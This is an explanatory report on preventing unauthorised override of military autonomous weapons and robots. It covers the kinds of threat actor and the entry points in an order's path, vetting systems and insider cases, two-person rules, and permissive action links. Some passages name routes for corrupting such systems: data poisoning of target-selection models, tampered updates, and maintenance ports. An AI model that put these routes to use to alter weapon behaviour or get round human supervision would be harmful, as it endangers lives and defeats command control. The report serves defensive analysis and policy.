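# Preventing unauthorised access to military AI and robots: vetting, technical protection and the gaps in design and deployment

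## What an unauthorised override is and where it can enter

An unauthorised override happens when someone without the right to do so commands, alters or shuts down an autonomous military system. This person may be an officer acting against orders, an intruder on a network, an enemy soldier who has captured the machine, or an employee of the company that wrote its software. Armed forces try to prevent overrides by vetting the people who get access, splitting authority so that nobody can take a critical step alone, and using technical protections such as coded radio links and software checks.

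An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition is disputed. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat the very similar wording of the US Department of Defense (DoD) as the standard view, but object that it covers missile interceptors and even landmines. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a Pentagon push to put AI into weapons while nobody agrees on what the term means. The breadth of the definition does little harm in a study of overrides, because the risk depends on whether a machine receives orders, data or software from elsewhere. A landmine with no receiver, for example, gives an intruder very little to exploit.

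Armed robots that take orders are already in service. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists two uncrewed ground vehicles, the Russian Uran-9 and the Estonian THeMIS, among the AI-enabled systems that armies have deployed. In the autumn of 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later the officials in charge issued a memo with deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

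Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) gave an early statement of the problem in one paragraph of *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research. They compared the danger to a familiar one with nuclear weapons, that a single rogue officer might be able to take control of the machines and unleash them, or override their programming to commit some unlawful act. They divided prevention into a human problem (developing ethical and competent officers), an organisational problem (providing procedural safeguards) and a technical problem (building in safeguards). They saw nothing unique in this worry that should hold back robots if it does not hold back other technologies, but they asked designers and commanders to consider it when designing and deploying a system.

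Most defences still fit one of the three categories, though some fit more than one. A rule that two people must approve a shot is a procedure while it exists only on paper, and becomes a technical safeguard once the machine is built not to fire without both approvals.

### Access, permission and right

Access is the ability to reach a system, whether by keyboard, by cable or by walking up to it. NIST, the US standards agency, defines access control as granting or denying requests to use information systems or to enter physical facilities. On computers, it usually has two steps. The first is authentication, which NIST describes as "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device". The second is authorisation, which determines what that user or program may do. NIST uses "authorisation" for both the privileges and the act of granting them.

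Neither step can establish whether an order is rightful. A lieutenant whose account includes permission to arm a robot keeps that permission even when the order to do so is unlawful. An override is therefore unauthorised if the person has no right to make it under the law and the chain of command, even if their account has every permission.

The word "override" is neutral. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's rules for autonomous weapons, uses it for something desirable. Operators can override a supervised weapon to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but an intruder would want that same control.

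The rules also require anti-tamper measures and cybersecurity to match the possible consequences of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". An earlier version referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The newer wording is broader because it also covers an intruder who shuts a robot down without taking control of it. But "unauthorized parties" describes an outsider better than it describes the rogue officer of 2008, who has a valid account. For people like him, DoD relies mostly on a rule of conduct that requires those who direct or operate the weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

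*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 audit by the US Congress's watchdog, GAO, defines three terms that security engineers also use. Confidentiality means limiting information and access to authorised users, integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or deleted information, and availability means that the system is there when its users need it. A false order or altered program damages integrity, and a hostile shutdown damages availability. Stealing a password breaches confidentiality and does nothing to the robot by itself, but it may be the first step in an attack that does.

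### Four actors

An insider has legitimate access and misuses it, so every check can work as designed and still let a wrongful order through. GAO calls the people who operate a weapon a significant source of vulnerability for any system. Malice is only part of the problem, because people also make mistakes and fall for tricks.

An outsider with stolen access uses somebody else's password, card or key. The computer can confirm that the credential is genuine, but not who is using it unless the designers added a further check. GAO describes how such attackers often take the easiest way in, widen their access from there and may then wait for a useful moment.

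An enemy who captures a machine has its hardware and often plenty of time to work on it. Passwords and permissions then offer less protection because the captor can tamper with the component that enforces them. Lin and colleagues asked what could stop an enemy from turning a captured robot against its former owners.

An override can also enter through the supplier, whose software the unit installs because it is genuine. An employee may insert the override, or someone who has broken into the company. DoD lists infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the causes of weapon failure. Suppliers also rely on software from others. GAO notes that many weapons run on commercial and open-source software and inherit its weaknesses.

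The 2008 paragraph on overrides deals only with the insider. The paragraph before it covers hacking and capture as ways in which robots might "run amok". Neither paragraph mentions the supplier. This omission matters because a defence against one actor may do nothing about another. Vetting officers does not hinder an enemy who captures a robot and modifies it, and even a perfectly encrypted radio link will carry a treacherous officer's orders. The threats can also combine, since a captor who extracts a working key from one robot can use it to access the others.

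### The path of an order

Suppose an operator wants a robot to guard a road and fire on any military vehicle that crosses a line on the map. The operator logs in at a control station and enters the instruction. The station's software checks that the account is authorised to give this order, then sends it to the radio as a message. The robot's receiver checks the message and passes it to the onboard computer, which combines it with stored settings (where the robot may go, what counts as a target) and camera data. When a vehicle crosses the line, the computer signals the weapon mount and the weapon fires.

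A false order can enter at each step. At the station, it can come from the operator, from someone using the operator's login, or from altered software that sends a different order from the one shown on screen. On the radio link, it can come from a transmitter that imitates the station. A jammer can also force a shutdown by drowning out the signal, if the robot is programmed to stop when it loses the signal.

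Inside the machine, the danger is that a component will accept commands from any other component. In a civilian example from 2015 cited by GAO, researchers remotely entered a Jeep Cherokee through an internet-connected component and reached the internal network that joins the car's control units. They could then shut off the engine and control the brakes. A weapon mount that fires on any signal from the robot's internal wiring would have the same weakness.

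An override can also enter without going through the operator. One route is the maintenance port, which maintainers use to read faults and change settings. Another is a software update, which replaces parts of the system's code. If an AI model picks out targets, its training data is also a route, because it shapes the model's behaviour before the robot reaches the unit. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists data poisoning (planting misleading examples in that data) among the ways adversaries will exploit an opponent's reliance on autonomy. GAO reports that the Pentagon's test office regards any exchange of information as a potential access point. Even a system with no internet connection may take in data from USB devices and discs.

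These entry points differ as much in timing as in location. A false radio order takes effect at once, and somebody may notice. A change delivered in an update can remain in the robot for weeks before it takes effect, and poisoned data may predate the robot. The override may therefore already be in place when the operator logs in. If it is, the robot will not carry out a genuine order as intended, even if the radio link works perfectly.

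Decoys fall just outside the definition. An enemy who disguises a truck may cause the robot to make a wrong choice, but he has not given it an order, altered it or shut it down. DoD groups decoys with cyber-attacks, jamming and supply-chain infiltration as causes of "failure". This grouping makes sense for testers, who want to know whether the weapon works, but passwords and locks don't protect against decoys.

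### A unit of twenty robots

A hypothetical unit has 20 armed robots, two control stations, 12 operators (including the officer in charge), six maintainers and one supplier that sends software updates. How many of them could change the behaviour of one robot, and how many could change all 20 in a single action?

The answer depends on how the unit is set up. In an open arrangement, any operator can log in at either station, either station can command every robot, and any maintainer can load software onto the whole fleet from a shared server. In a divided arrangement, each station has its own six operators and commands only ten robots, and maintainers must connect to robots one at a time by cable. The supplier's updates go to all 20 robots in both arrangements.

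| | One given robot, open | All 20 at once, open | One given robot, divided | All 20 at once, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Maintainers | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Supplier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 19 | 13 | 1 |

With the same people and robots, the number who can turn the whole fleet falls from 19 to one. The one left is the supplier, counted as one for convenience although it may employ hundreds of people. The division also has drawbacks. If one station is destroyed, ten robots stand idle, and maintainers need 20 visits to repair the software they install by cable. Two operators, one from each station, could still turn the whole fleet by acting together, and a patient maintainer could do it by working through the robots one by one.

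The table has no row for outsiders because an outsider gains the access of someone already listed. If he steals an operator's login, he can do whatever that operator can. Someone who captures a robot starts with access to that robot alone, but if all 20 robots share a secret key, he may be able to use it to access the rest.

### Is there anything unique about robots?

Lin and colleagues wrote in 2008 that there did "not yet appear" to be anything unique that should hinder development, and the case for this claim is good. Officers could misuse artillery, aircraft and nuclear weapons long before robots existed, and nuclear forces responded with coded locks and rules that require two people. GAO also found that weapon systems, however unusual their form, share many of the vulnerabilities of other computer systems. But "not yet" leaves room for a later change of mind, and the claim does not mean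 the danger is small.

A robot has no crew who can refuse an order. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that government accountability rests partly on soldiers and officials who refuse or delay plainly unlawful orders, as various South Korean commanders did during the 2024 constitutional crisis. Machines that simply follow instructions would remove that check.

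Soldiers' refusal to obey unlawful orders is an unreliable check. Soldiers have carried out plenty of such orders, and Lin and colleagues hoped that robots would commit fewer crimes than people do. Suppose that 20 crews each have a 90 per cent chance of obeying an unlawful order, and that they decide independently. On average 18 crews obey, so refusal removes little firepower. But the chance that nobody refuses is only about 12 per cent (0.9^20), and even one refusal can raise the alarm. Real crews influence one another, so the true figure could be well above or below this. A fleet that takes its orders from a single login has no crews deciding separately whether to obey.

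Lin and colleagues imagined a robot that refuses an order to attack a house when it detects children inside. Such a rule might stop a rogue operator who cannot edit the software, but it would not stop anyone who can. In the hypothetical unit, the people able to edit the software always include the supplier.

The other objection concerns scale. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argued that autonomous weapons carry a qualitatively different risk from weapons that need a person to approve each engagement. The damage a failing system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs before someone corrects it. Many weapons of the same type can also fail together if they share a fault. He named hacking as one possible cause of many weapons attacking friendly forces at once. In the hypothetical unit, one robot that misbehaves for two minutes creates two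 robot-minutes of danger, while an intruder who takes over all 20 and locks out the stations for half an hour creates 600.

Scale is also a problem for crewed aircraft, since a bad update could reach every one that runs the same software. But pilots might notice and stop, so the two objections are much stronger together than apart. Lin and colleagues came close to this point in the paragraph before the one on overrides, where they called it a "new element" that earlier weapons still needed a human operator. They regarded that operator as the "soft underbelly" of the system and did not consider that he might also be a safeguard.

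The claim therefore holds for the kinds of defence required, which are still people, procedures and engineering. It is much less convincing as a reason to expect that the safeguards of crewed weapons will be enough for robots, because the crew was one of those safeguards. Keeping a person in charge of each shot restores some of the protection, but ARI warns that under realistic conditions supervision of fast-acting weapons turns into rubber-stamping, and a corrupted update can bypass the supervisor. Forethought suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one human can command. The divided arrangement limits each operator to ten robots, but the supplier can still reach 20.

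## Vetting the people who have access

The hypothetical unit of 20 robots has 12 operators and six maintainers, and an unknown number of people at the supplier can alter its updates. Any of them might misuse their access. Vetting means checking a person's background and conduct before they get access and for as long as they have it. It is meant to keep out people who would do harm, while most other defences limit what an insider can do.

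### How someone gets a US clearance

A security clearance lets someone see classified information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide from the research organisation RAND by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, explains that people cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A government agency or a cleared contractor must first sponsor them for a job that needs one.

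The applicant fills in a long questionnaire and, for many posts, gives fingerprints. The agency runs quick checks of credit, citizenship and police databases, and may then let the person start work on an interim clearance. Next, an investigator verifies the answers, searches records and, where the post requires it, interviews the applicant and people who know them.

An adjudicator, not the investigator, makes the decision by weighing the file against 13 published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, debt, drug use, criminal conduct and misuse of computers. The adjudicator should judge the whole person, so an old conviction does not necessarily disqualify someone. Walsh and colleagues note that one agency may accept a risk that another refuses.

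Someone with a clearance may see specific information only if their duties require it, a condition called "need to know". For paper records, this is the equivalent of least privilege, the principle of giving each user only the access a task needs.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out more than 95 per cent of US background investigations. *Statement by Deputy Under Secretary of War for Intelligence and Security* (Overbaugh, 2026) reports 426,400 investigations at Secret level and 142,800 at Top Secret level in the 2025 fiscal year. In spring 2026, investigations took an average of 82 days for high-risk posts, including those that need Top Secret clearance, and 57 days for moderate-risk posts. These averages come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform.

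Many people start work before their investigation ends. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that about 80 per cent do not have to wait for a final decision. Only about half of agencies supplied data, and the figure covers every kind of federal job, so the share among weapons staff could be different. But where a unit accepts interim clearances, a new maintainer may have access for weeks based only on a form and some database checks.

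### Continuous vetting

Until recently, a cleared person faced a new investigation every five to ten years. Someone who ran up large debts a year after being cleared was supposed to report them, but if they didn't, the government might not find out for a long time.

Continuous vetting replaces this cycle with automated checks that run all the time. Walsh and colleagues list seven categories of information that these checks cover: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records, and information specific to the agency. A match produces an alert, which security staff assess and may pass to an investigator. The person also completes a fresh questionnaire every five years. Some alerts come from Rap Back, an FBI service that notifies an employer when police record a new arrest against stored fingerprints. DCSA (2026) announced in February that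 it was extending Rap Back to more contractor staff.

DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports that about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors are under continuous vetting. Walsh and colleagues write that all government employees, contractors and service members are now in the system, but the council's figure for spring 2026 was 78 per cent of the vetted workforce. The main gap is in posts where misconduct could damage public trust but not national security; only 54 per cent of the people in those posts were enrolled. The national security workforce, which includes most people who would handle a classified weapon, is already enrolled, but in an intermediate version of the system with fewer capabilities than the final one.

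The final version is part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018 and has gone badly. The reform depends on a new computer system that the Pentagon expected to finish in 2019. In *Personnel Vetting*, testimony for GAO, Czyz (2026) reported that the Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion on this system and its predecessors by the end of fiscal 2024 and expected to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Overbaugh, then DCSA's acting director, told Congress that his predecessors' account of progress had been "too rosy". He promised to complete the transition by fiscal 2028.

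In June 2026 DCSA stopped offering the old periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. In the same quarter the council rated the reform's management of risk "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, because of delays in improving continuous vetting. DCSA has therefore largely ended the old check before its replacement is complete. The change probably still improves the vetting of people in sensitive posts. Automated daily checks are more limited and cannot include interviews with neighbours, but they can catch an arrest years earlier than a thorough check every six years.

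Alerts also create a backlog of follow-up investigations, which rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the council's supplemental metrics. In *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, Jamison (2026) reported that contractors had complained about how the agency handles alerts.

DCSA hopes that AI will help with vetting. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who described using it for "little tiny decisions" whose results then go to a human. The agency's insider-threat centre also uses AI to spot risks earlier. Its director, James Shappell, stressed at a webinar covered by MeriTalk that a human stays in the loop.

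Human review helps more with the software's false alarms, which a reviewer can dismiss, than with risks the software misses. The existing eVetting service decides simple cases automatically, which spares agencies a manual review. A future offender with a clean record is a simple case, so perhaps no human will look at it.

### How Britain does it

Britain also clears people at several levels. Its Security Check relies mainly on records, including criminal, credit and Security Service files. Developed Vetting, for people with frequent access to top secret material, adds a long, intrusive interview with the applicant and inquiries with people who know them.

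The British system differs from the US one mainly after clearance, when it relies more on renewal at fixed intervals and, for people with Developed Vetting, on a yearly security appraisal that involves the line manager. A manager may notice that someone has become bitter or secretive, which credit records would not show. But managers may be reluctant to report staff they like or depend on, or to do the paperwork, and the cases below suggest that this is a serious weakness.

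### The stricter programme for nuclear weapons

In addition to ordinary security clearances, the US armed forces vet people who work with nuclear weapons through the Personnel Reliability Program, which began during the Cold War and later spread to chemical and biological work. It is used to assess whether a person is fit, on any given day, to be near a weapon, whereas a clearance is mainly a judgement about whether they will protect information.

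Before someone takes up such duties, medical staff review their physical and mental health, and a certifying official in the unit examines their record and decides whether to accept them. Evaluation then continues without a break and covers home life as well as work. Members must report changes in themselves and worrying behaviour in colleagues. A divorce, a new prescription or a drinking problem can lead to temporary or permanent suspension from nuclear duties.

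The rules state that removal from duty is not a punishment, because people will hide a bout of depression, or a friend's, if they expect a penalty for mentioning it. Losing the duty can still hurt a career, so people still have an incentive to stay silent.

According to Pentagon figures from the mid-1970s, the programme removed roughly 5,000 of nearly 120,000 people a year, or about 4 per cent. Recent figures are hard to find. At the 1970s rate, the hypothetical unit would lose about three of its 18 operators and maintainers every four years (18 × 0.04 × 4 ≈ 2.9) and would need trained substitutes. The removals show that the programme had effects, but they don't show how many of those people would ever have done harm.

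The programme also does not guarantee that colleagues speak up. Nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana worked under the strictest personnel rules in the US military, but in 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of them had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating and kept quiet.

The reliability programme covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but the public US rules contain no comparable programme for operators of autonomous weapons. DoD's directive on autonomous weapons requires the people who use them to be trained and to exercise appropriate care, but it does not require medical or psychological certification or oblige them to report on colleagues. An operator may well need an ordinary clearance because the system is classified, and commanders can remove someone they distrust, but neither measure is equivalent to a reliability programme.

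Whether such a programme is justified depends on the weapon. Nuclear warheads justify highly intrusive vetting because one misuse could kill hundreds of thousands of people. A single armed robot is closer to a machine gun, and armies do not require a psychological review each time a soldier is issued one. That comparison is less apt if one login commands a large fleet. A sensible threshold would be based on how much force one person can direct or disable, which would cover some maintainers and software staff before the operator of a single vehicle.

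### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that 100,000 people have access to military systems and ten of them would misuse that access. A screening method that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would be a remarkably good test of future behaviour.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would misuse access | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Would not | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |
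| Total | 1,009 | 98,991 | 100,000 |

The test flags about 1,009 people, but only nine of them are real offenders, so the chance that a flagged person would misuse access is slightly under 1 per cent. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When offenders are very rare, even a small error rate among the innocent produces far more false flags than true ones. The test also passes one offender, who can then cite his clean result.

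A flag still raises the chance that someone is an offender, from 1 in 10,000 before the test to about 1 in 112. That amply justifies a closer look, but it is very little reason to end someone's career.

One way to look more closely could be to give only the 1,009 a second test with the same error rates. It would flag about eight of the nine offenders and ten of the thousand innocent people, so nearly half of those still under suspicion would be offenders. But the two tests together would miss about two offenders instead of one. This calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If both rely on the same credit file, the second will tend to repeat the errors of the first.

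Real continuous vetting produces alerts on a similar scale. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job board for cleared workers, gives a rate of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred people each quarter, or about 1,130 a quarter for 100,000 people. The resemblance to the 1,009 is partly a coincidence, because an alert is not quite the same as a false flag. The arrest or debt behind an alert may be real and worth discussing with the employee, even though most people with debts never betray anyone.

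At the same rates, a unit of 18 people would include 0.0018 offenders on average, or one offender in about 550 such units. It would also produce 0.18 false flags on average, or one in every five or six units. Nearly every commander who handles a flag will therefore find that it was a mistake, and could naturally conclude that flags are a nuisance.

Better data could make vetting more accurate, but the kind of data matters more than the amount. Debt, divorce and foreign relatives are common, so they are weak evidence against any individual. Innocent people are much less likely to repeatedly open files unrelated to their jobs, so a colleague who sees someone doing this has much stronger evidence. In several of the best-known insider cases, somebody had evidence of this stronger kind.

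### Warning signs that went nowhere

Jack Teixeira was a young computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He enlisted in 2019 and received a Top Secret clearance in June 2021. His job was to maintain classified systems, which let him read the intelligence stored on them. The FBI estimated that he began posting secrets to an online chat group as early as February 2022, first as rewritten text and later as photographs of documents. Agents arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

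Colleagues had noticed him several times. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), somebody saw him viewing intelligence in July or August 2022 and told his supervisor, who wrote nothing down. In September a colleague saw him copying from intelligence products onto a sticky note. Supervisors told him to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had shredded it. In October he asked and answered suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing, and was ordered to stop his "deep dives". In January 2023 a colleague saw him viewing intelligence again.

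This time the unit told security officials, but gave them a heavily watered-down account without the written memos. The inspector general found that three people who understood their duty to report had deliberately not done so. Some feared that security officials might "overreact". He judged that proper reporting could have stopped the leaks several months earlier. The Air National Guard took action against 15 people for dereliction of duty, as CBS News reported in *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"...* (2023).

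Teixeira's background check had also turned up negative information, which the adjudicator considered before granting the clearance. That decision may have been reasonable given what was known at the time. But the agency did not routinely share such details with units, so his supervisors had no reason to connect the incidents they saw with an earlier concern. The inspector general thought they might have acted faster if they had known.

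The unit also did not enforce the need-to-know rule. Many members believed that a clearance and a login entitled them to read whatever they could find, and commanders had encouraged the computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings to motivate them. At night, small crews worked with little supervision and without any monitoring of what they printed.

Teixeira leaked secrets, but a maintainer with wide access, poor supervision and colleagues reluctant to report him could just as well alter a weapon's software. In one respect this would be harder to catch, because the altered software would not appear in a chat group as the leaked documents did.

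Bruce Ivins's guilt is less certain. In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and he helped the FBI analyse the evidence. Investigators first pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom they later cleared, and then concluded that Ivins had acted alone. He killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

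The FBI had traced the spores genetically to a flask in Ivins's care. It also cited his late hours alone in the laboratory and what it considered attempts to mislead investigators. But other people had access to material from the flask, and some colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the powder unnoticed. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's case, so its finding does not settle whether he was guilty.

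Whether or not Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the Army failed to vet him properly and gave him access to anthrax for years. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records with a court's permission. It reported in 2011 that he had a long history of mental disturbance that would have disqualified him from a clearance if the Army had known of it. In 2000, he had told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. The panel found that officials could have obtained the relevant records by asking for them.

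### Why organisations miss them

Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, collected security failures involving insiders at armies, banks, nuclear plants and bodyguard units. They found that organisations proud of their carefully chosen staff are often the worst at imagining that one of them could be a traitor. Casinos and diamond mines expect theft, while intelligence agencies and nuclear facilities stress loyalty. This is good for morale, but managers come to believe that insiders are a threat only in other organisations, an assumption Bunn and Sagan call "not in my organization".

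Their most dramatic example is the assassination of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984. After she ordered an assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, her security staff prepared for an attack from outside. Officials suggested moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because it would damage her reputation as a secular leader. Two of the guards, one of them a personal favourite, killed her. Bunn and Sagan call the tendency to trust people because one likes them a halo effect. They do not dwell on the fact that removing all the Sikh guards would have meant treating many loyal people as suspects because of their religion. The base-rate arithmetic shows how many of them would have been innocent.

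Careers and paperwork also hinder vetting. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009 after years of openly defending suicide bombers. Bunn and Sagan, drawing on work by Amy Zegart, explain that nobody had removed him because the procedure was slow and burdensome for any officer who started it, and because the Army was short of psychiatrists. Each post also kept its own detailed files on him and destroyed them when he moved. The evaluations that followed him were mostly yes-or-no answers, and all of them were positive.

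These causes are more worrying for vetting than the false flags, because better screening software does not remove them. Hasan's colleagues heard his statements themselves and did not need software to detect them. Something similar may be true of the immigration staff in *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026). An inspector general found that they had kept their posts after concerns arose, although the Department of Homeland Security disputes that they held national security positions without appropriate vetting.

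These lessons are in some tension with the base-rate problem. If most flags are wrong, a supervisor who hesitates to report a colleague is behaving sensibly from his own point of view. The solution is to make reporting less harmful to either side. If a report leads to a quiet inquiry and perhaps a temporary loss of access on full pay, a false alarm does limited damage and supervisors have less reason to fear an overreaction. The nuclear programme's principle that suspension is not punishment supports this approach.

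### What vetting cannot stop

Vetting does nothing about a thief who uses a loyal operator's password, because the operator really did pass every check.

Loyal people can be coerced too. In 2004 robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where opening the vault required two managers. Bunn and Sagan recount how the gang took the families of two employees hostage to force the men to help. Prosecutors later charged one of the men as a willing participant, but he was acquitted. No background check could have prevented the robbery if the men were acting to protect their families, and the case shows that two-person rules have limits too.

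People can also change after they pass vetting. Leonid Smirnov had worked for many years at a Russian nuclear facility before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Continuous vetting is meant to catch such changes, but it can only detect those that leave some trace. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed lie detector tests while he was spying for Moscow.

Vetting, almost by definition, cannot prevent honest mistakes. A maintainer who loads the wrong file, or lets in a visitor wearing a convincing uniform, may have a clean record and good intentions.

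Vetting can't screen remote intruders, because they never apply for a clearance. They can also steal vetting files and use them against the people vetted. In 2015 the US government discovered that intruders had stolen such files on more than 22 million people, according to Czyz's testimony. The files can list debts, affairs, foreign relatives and past drug use, because applicants have to disclose them. This information is very useful to a foreign intelligence service looking for someone to bribe or blackmail.

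### The case for vetting anyway

One reply is that vetting deters some people with something to hide from applying, and makes others behave because they expect to be checked. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, since people who decide not to apply leave no record of why.

Deterrence would also make vetting look less effective than it is. If half of the ten offenders in the example stay away, screening catches four or five people instead of nine while still wrongly flagging a thousand. The share of correct flags falls by about half, even though there are fewer offenders inside. A low hit rate is therefore not good evidence that vetting is useless, and it is no evidence that vetting deters anyone.

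Technical controls still depend on trusted people, because somebody has to run them. An administrator decides which accounts may arm a robot, and others keep the secret keys or read the activity logs. Teixeira's clearance mattered so much because the network could not work without people in jobs like his. *Seven science-based commandments for understanding and countering insider threats* draws on 35 years of research to argue for using social science alongside technology, and this dependence on people strongly supports its argument.

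Technical controls can, however, reduce the number of people who need that much trust. Suppose better design leaves only 1,000 of the 100,000 with access that could affect a whole fleet. At the same rates, screening them would produce about ten false flags, few enough for an experienced investigator to look into each one properly. The expected number of offenders among them would be 0.1, and the chance of missing one would be about 1 in 100. Vetting works much better on a small group, provided the other 99,000 cannot get the same access another way.

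## Requiring two people or a code before a weapon can act

Vetting will always let a few of the wrong people through, so nuclear forces also arrange their work so that no single officer can launch a missile. One method is the two-person rule, under which no one can carry out a critical action alone. The other is a lock that stays shut until someone outside the crew supplies the code. These methods are much older than armed robots and are obvious models for controlling them.

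### The Minuteman launch crew

The US Air Force has kept Minuteman land-based nuclear missiles ready since the early 1960s. Two officers wait in an underground launch control centre for an order, which would arrive as a coded message.

The two launch officers must first establish that the order is genuine. They open a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. The safe holds a sealed authenticator, which is an envelope with a verification code inside. Both officers compare this code with the one in the order. If the codes match, each officer puts a launch key into the console and they turn the keys together. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* explains that the keyholes on the older Minuteman II were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to turn both keys.

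The present Minuteman III has a key and three switches that the crew must turn at the same moment. According to Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, this produces only one "launch vote", and a missile needs votes from two crews. A rogue launch would therefore normally take four officers. The voting also lets several crews together override one that tries to block an authorised launch.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires both members of a two-person team to be certified for nuclear work, to know the task, and to be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. A second person's presence alone is not enough, because a guard who doesn't understand warheads could watch a technician sabotage one without noticing.

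*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes authority, the legal right to order a launch, from ability, the physical means to carry it out. The president has the authority, but the launch keys are held by crews who cannot order a launch themselves. The two-person rule divides the ability to launch. Countries do this in different ways, for example by giving two people half a code each, or by sending separate orders to those who control the launchers and those who control the warheads.

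Crews have not always followed the rule. Blair (2015), who was a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote that crews blatantly violated it by sleeping on duty and that the Air Force deliberately ignored this. The Air Force later let one officer on a crew nap as long as the launch centre's blast door was shut. In 2013 it punished crews at two bases for leaving the door open while one officer slept, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *leaving the door open to more scrutiny*.

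### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a lock in a nuclear weapon system that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. The United States developed these locks because by 1960 it had spread nuclear weapons across Europe, some on allied aircraft. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) argues that the main fear was that an ally or an invading Soviet army would take the weapons, and that the locks were not aimed at rogue American launch officers.

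President Kennedy ordered the locks for all US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in June 1962. A memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, accompanies the order in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Wiesner listed four possible aims, from easiest to hardest:

1. stopping a psychotic individual
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of US control
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat
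4. making a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force.

He thought existing measures had at least partly achieved the first. The last was unachievable, because the weapon would have to destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock.

Many officers opposed the locks because they resented the suggestion that the military could not be trusted and feared that a lock might fail in wartime. Wiesner replied that the hardware was simple and would not make the weapons less reliable, although a weapon would stay locked if its code never arrived. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy supported the locks but worried about fitting them to every weapon before anyone had experience of using them. According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), the generals came to accept the locks because a locked weapon could safely go nearer the front,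 so the locks also encouraged the army to take more risk in where it placed its weapons.

The first version on some bombs was a crude mechanical combination lock covering the socket for a plug that the weapon needed to arm. Some later locks split the combination between two people. Electromechanical switches with four-digit codes came next, then six-digit versions that allowed a limited number of attempts. The newest type has a microprocessor and a 12-digit code, and disables the weapon after too many wrong entries. The change was slow, and about half of the locks were still mechanical in 1981.

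The limit on attempts is as important as the length of the code. A four-digit code has 10,000 combinations, so a thief with unlimited attempts will eventually find it. If a six-digit lock allows only ten attempts, the chance of guessing the code is 1 in 100,000.

Bellovin, a computer scientist, worked from public documents and says he knows nothing definite about how the locks work inside. But he draws a useful lesson for access control, which is to place the lock on the one path that every use of the weapon must take. On an armed robot, that means a lock between the onboard computer and the firing circuit, because a password at the control station protects only one of several routes to the weapon.

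### Were the Minuteman codes once all zeros?

Blair's best-known claim is that until 1977 the code for unlocking Minuteman missiles was 00000000, and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that such a code "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile.

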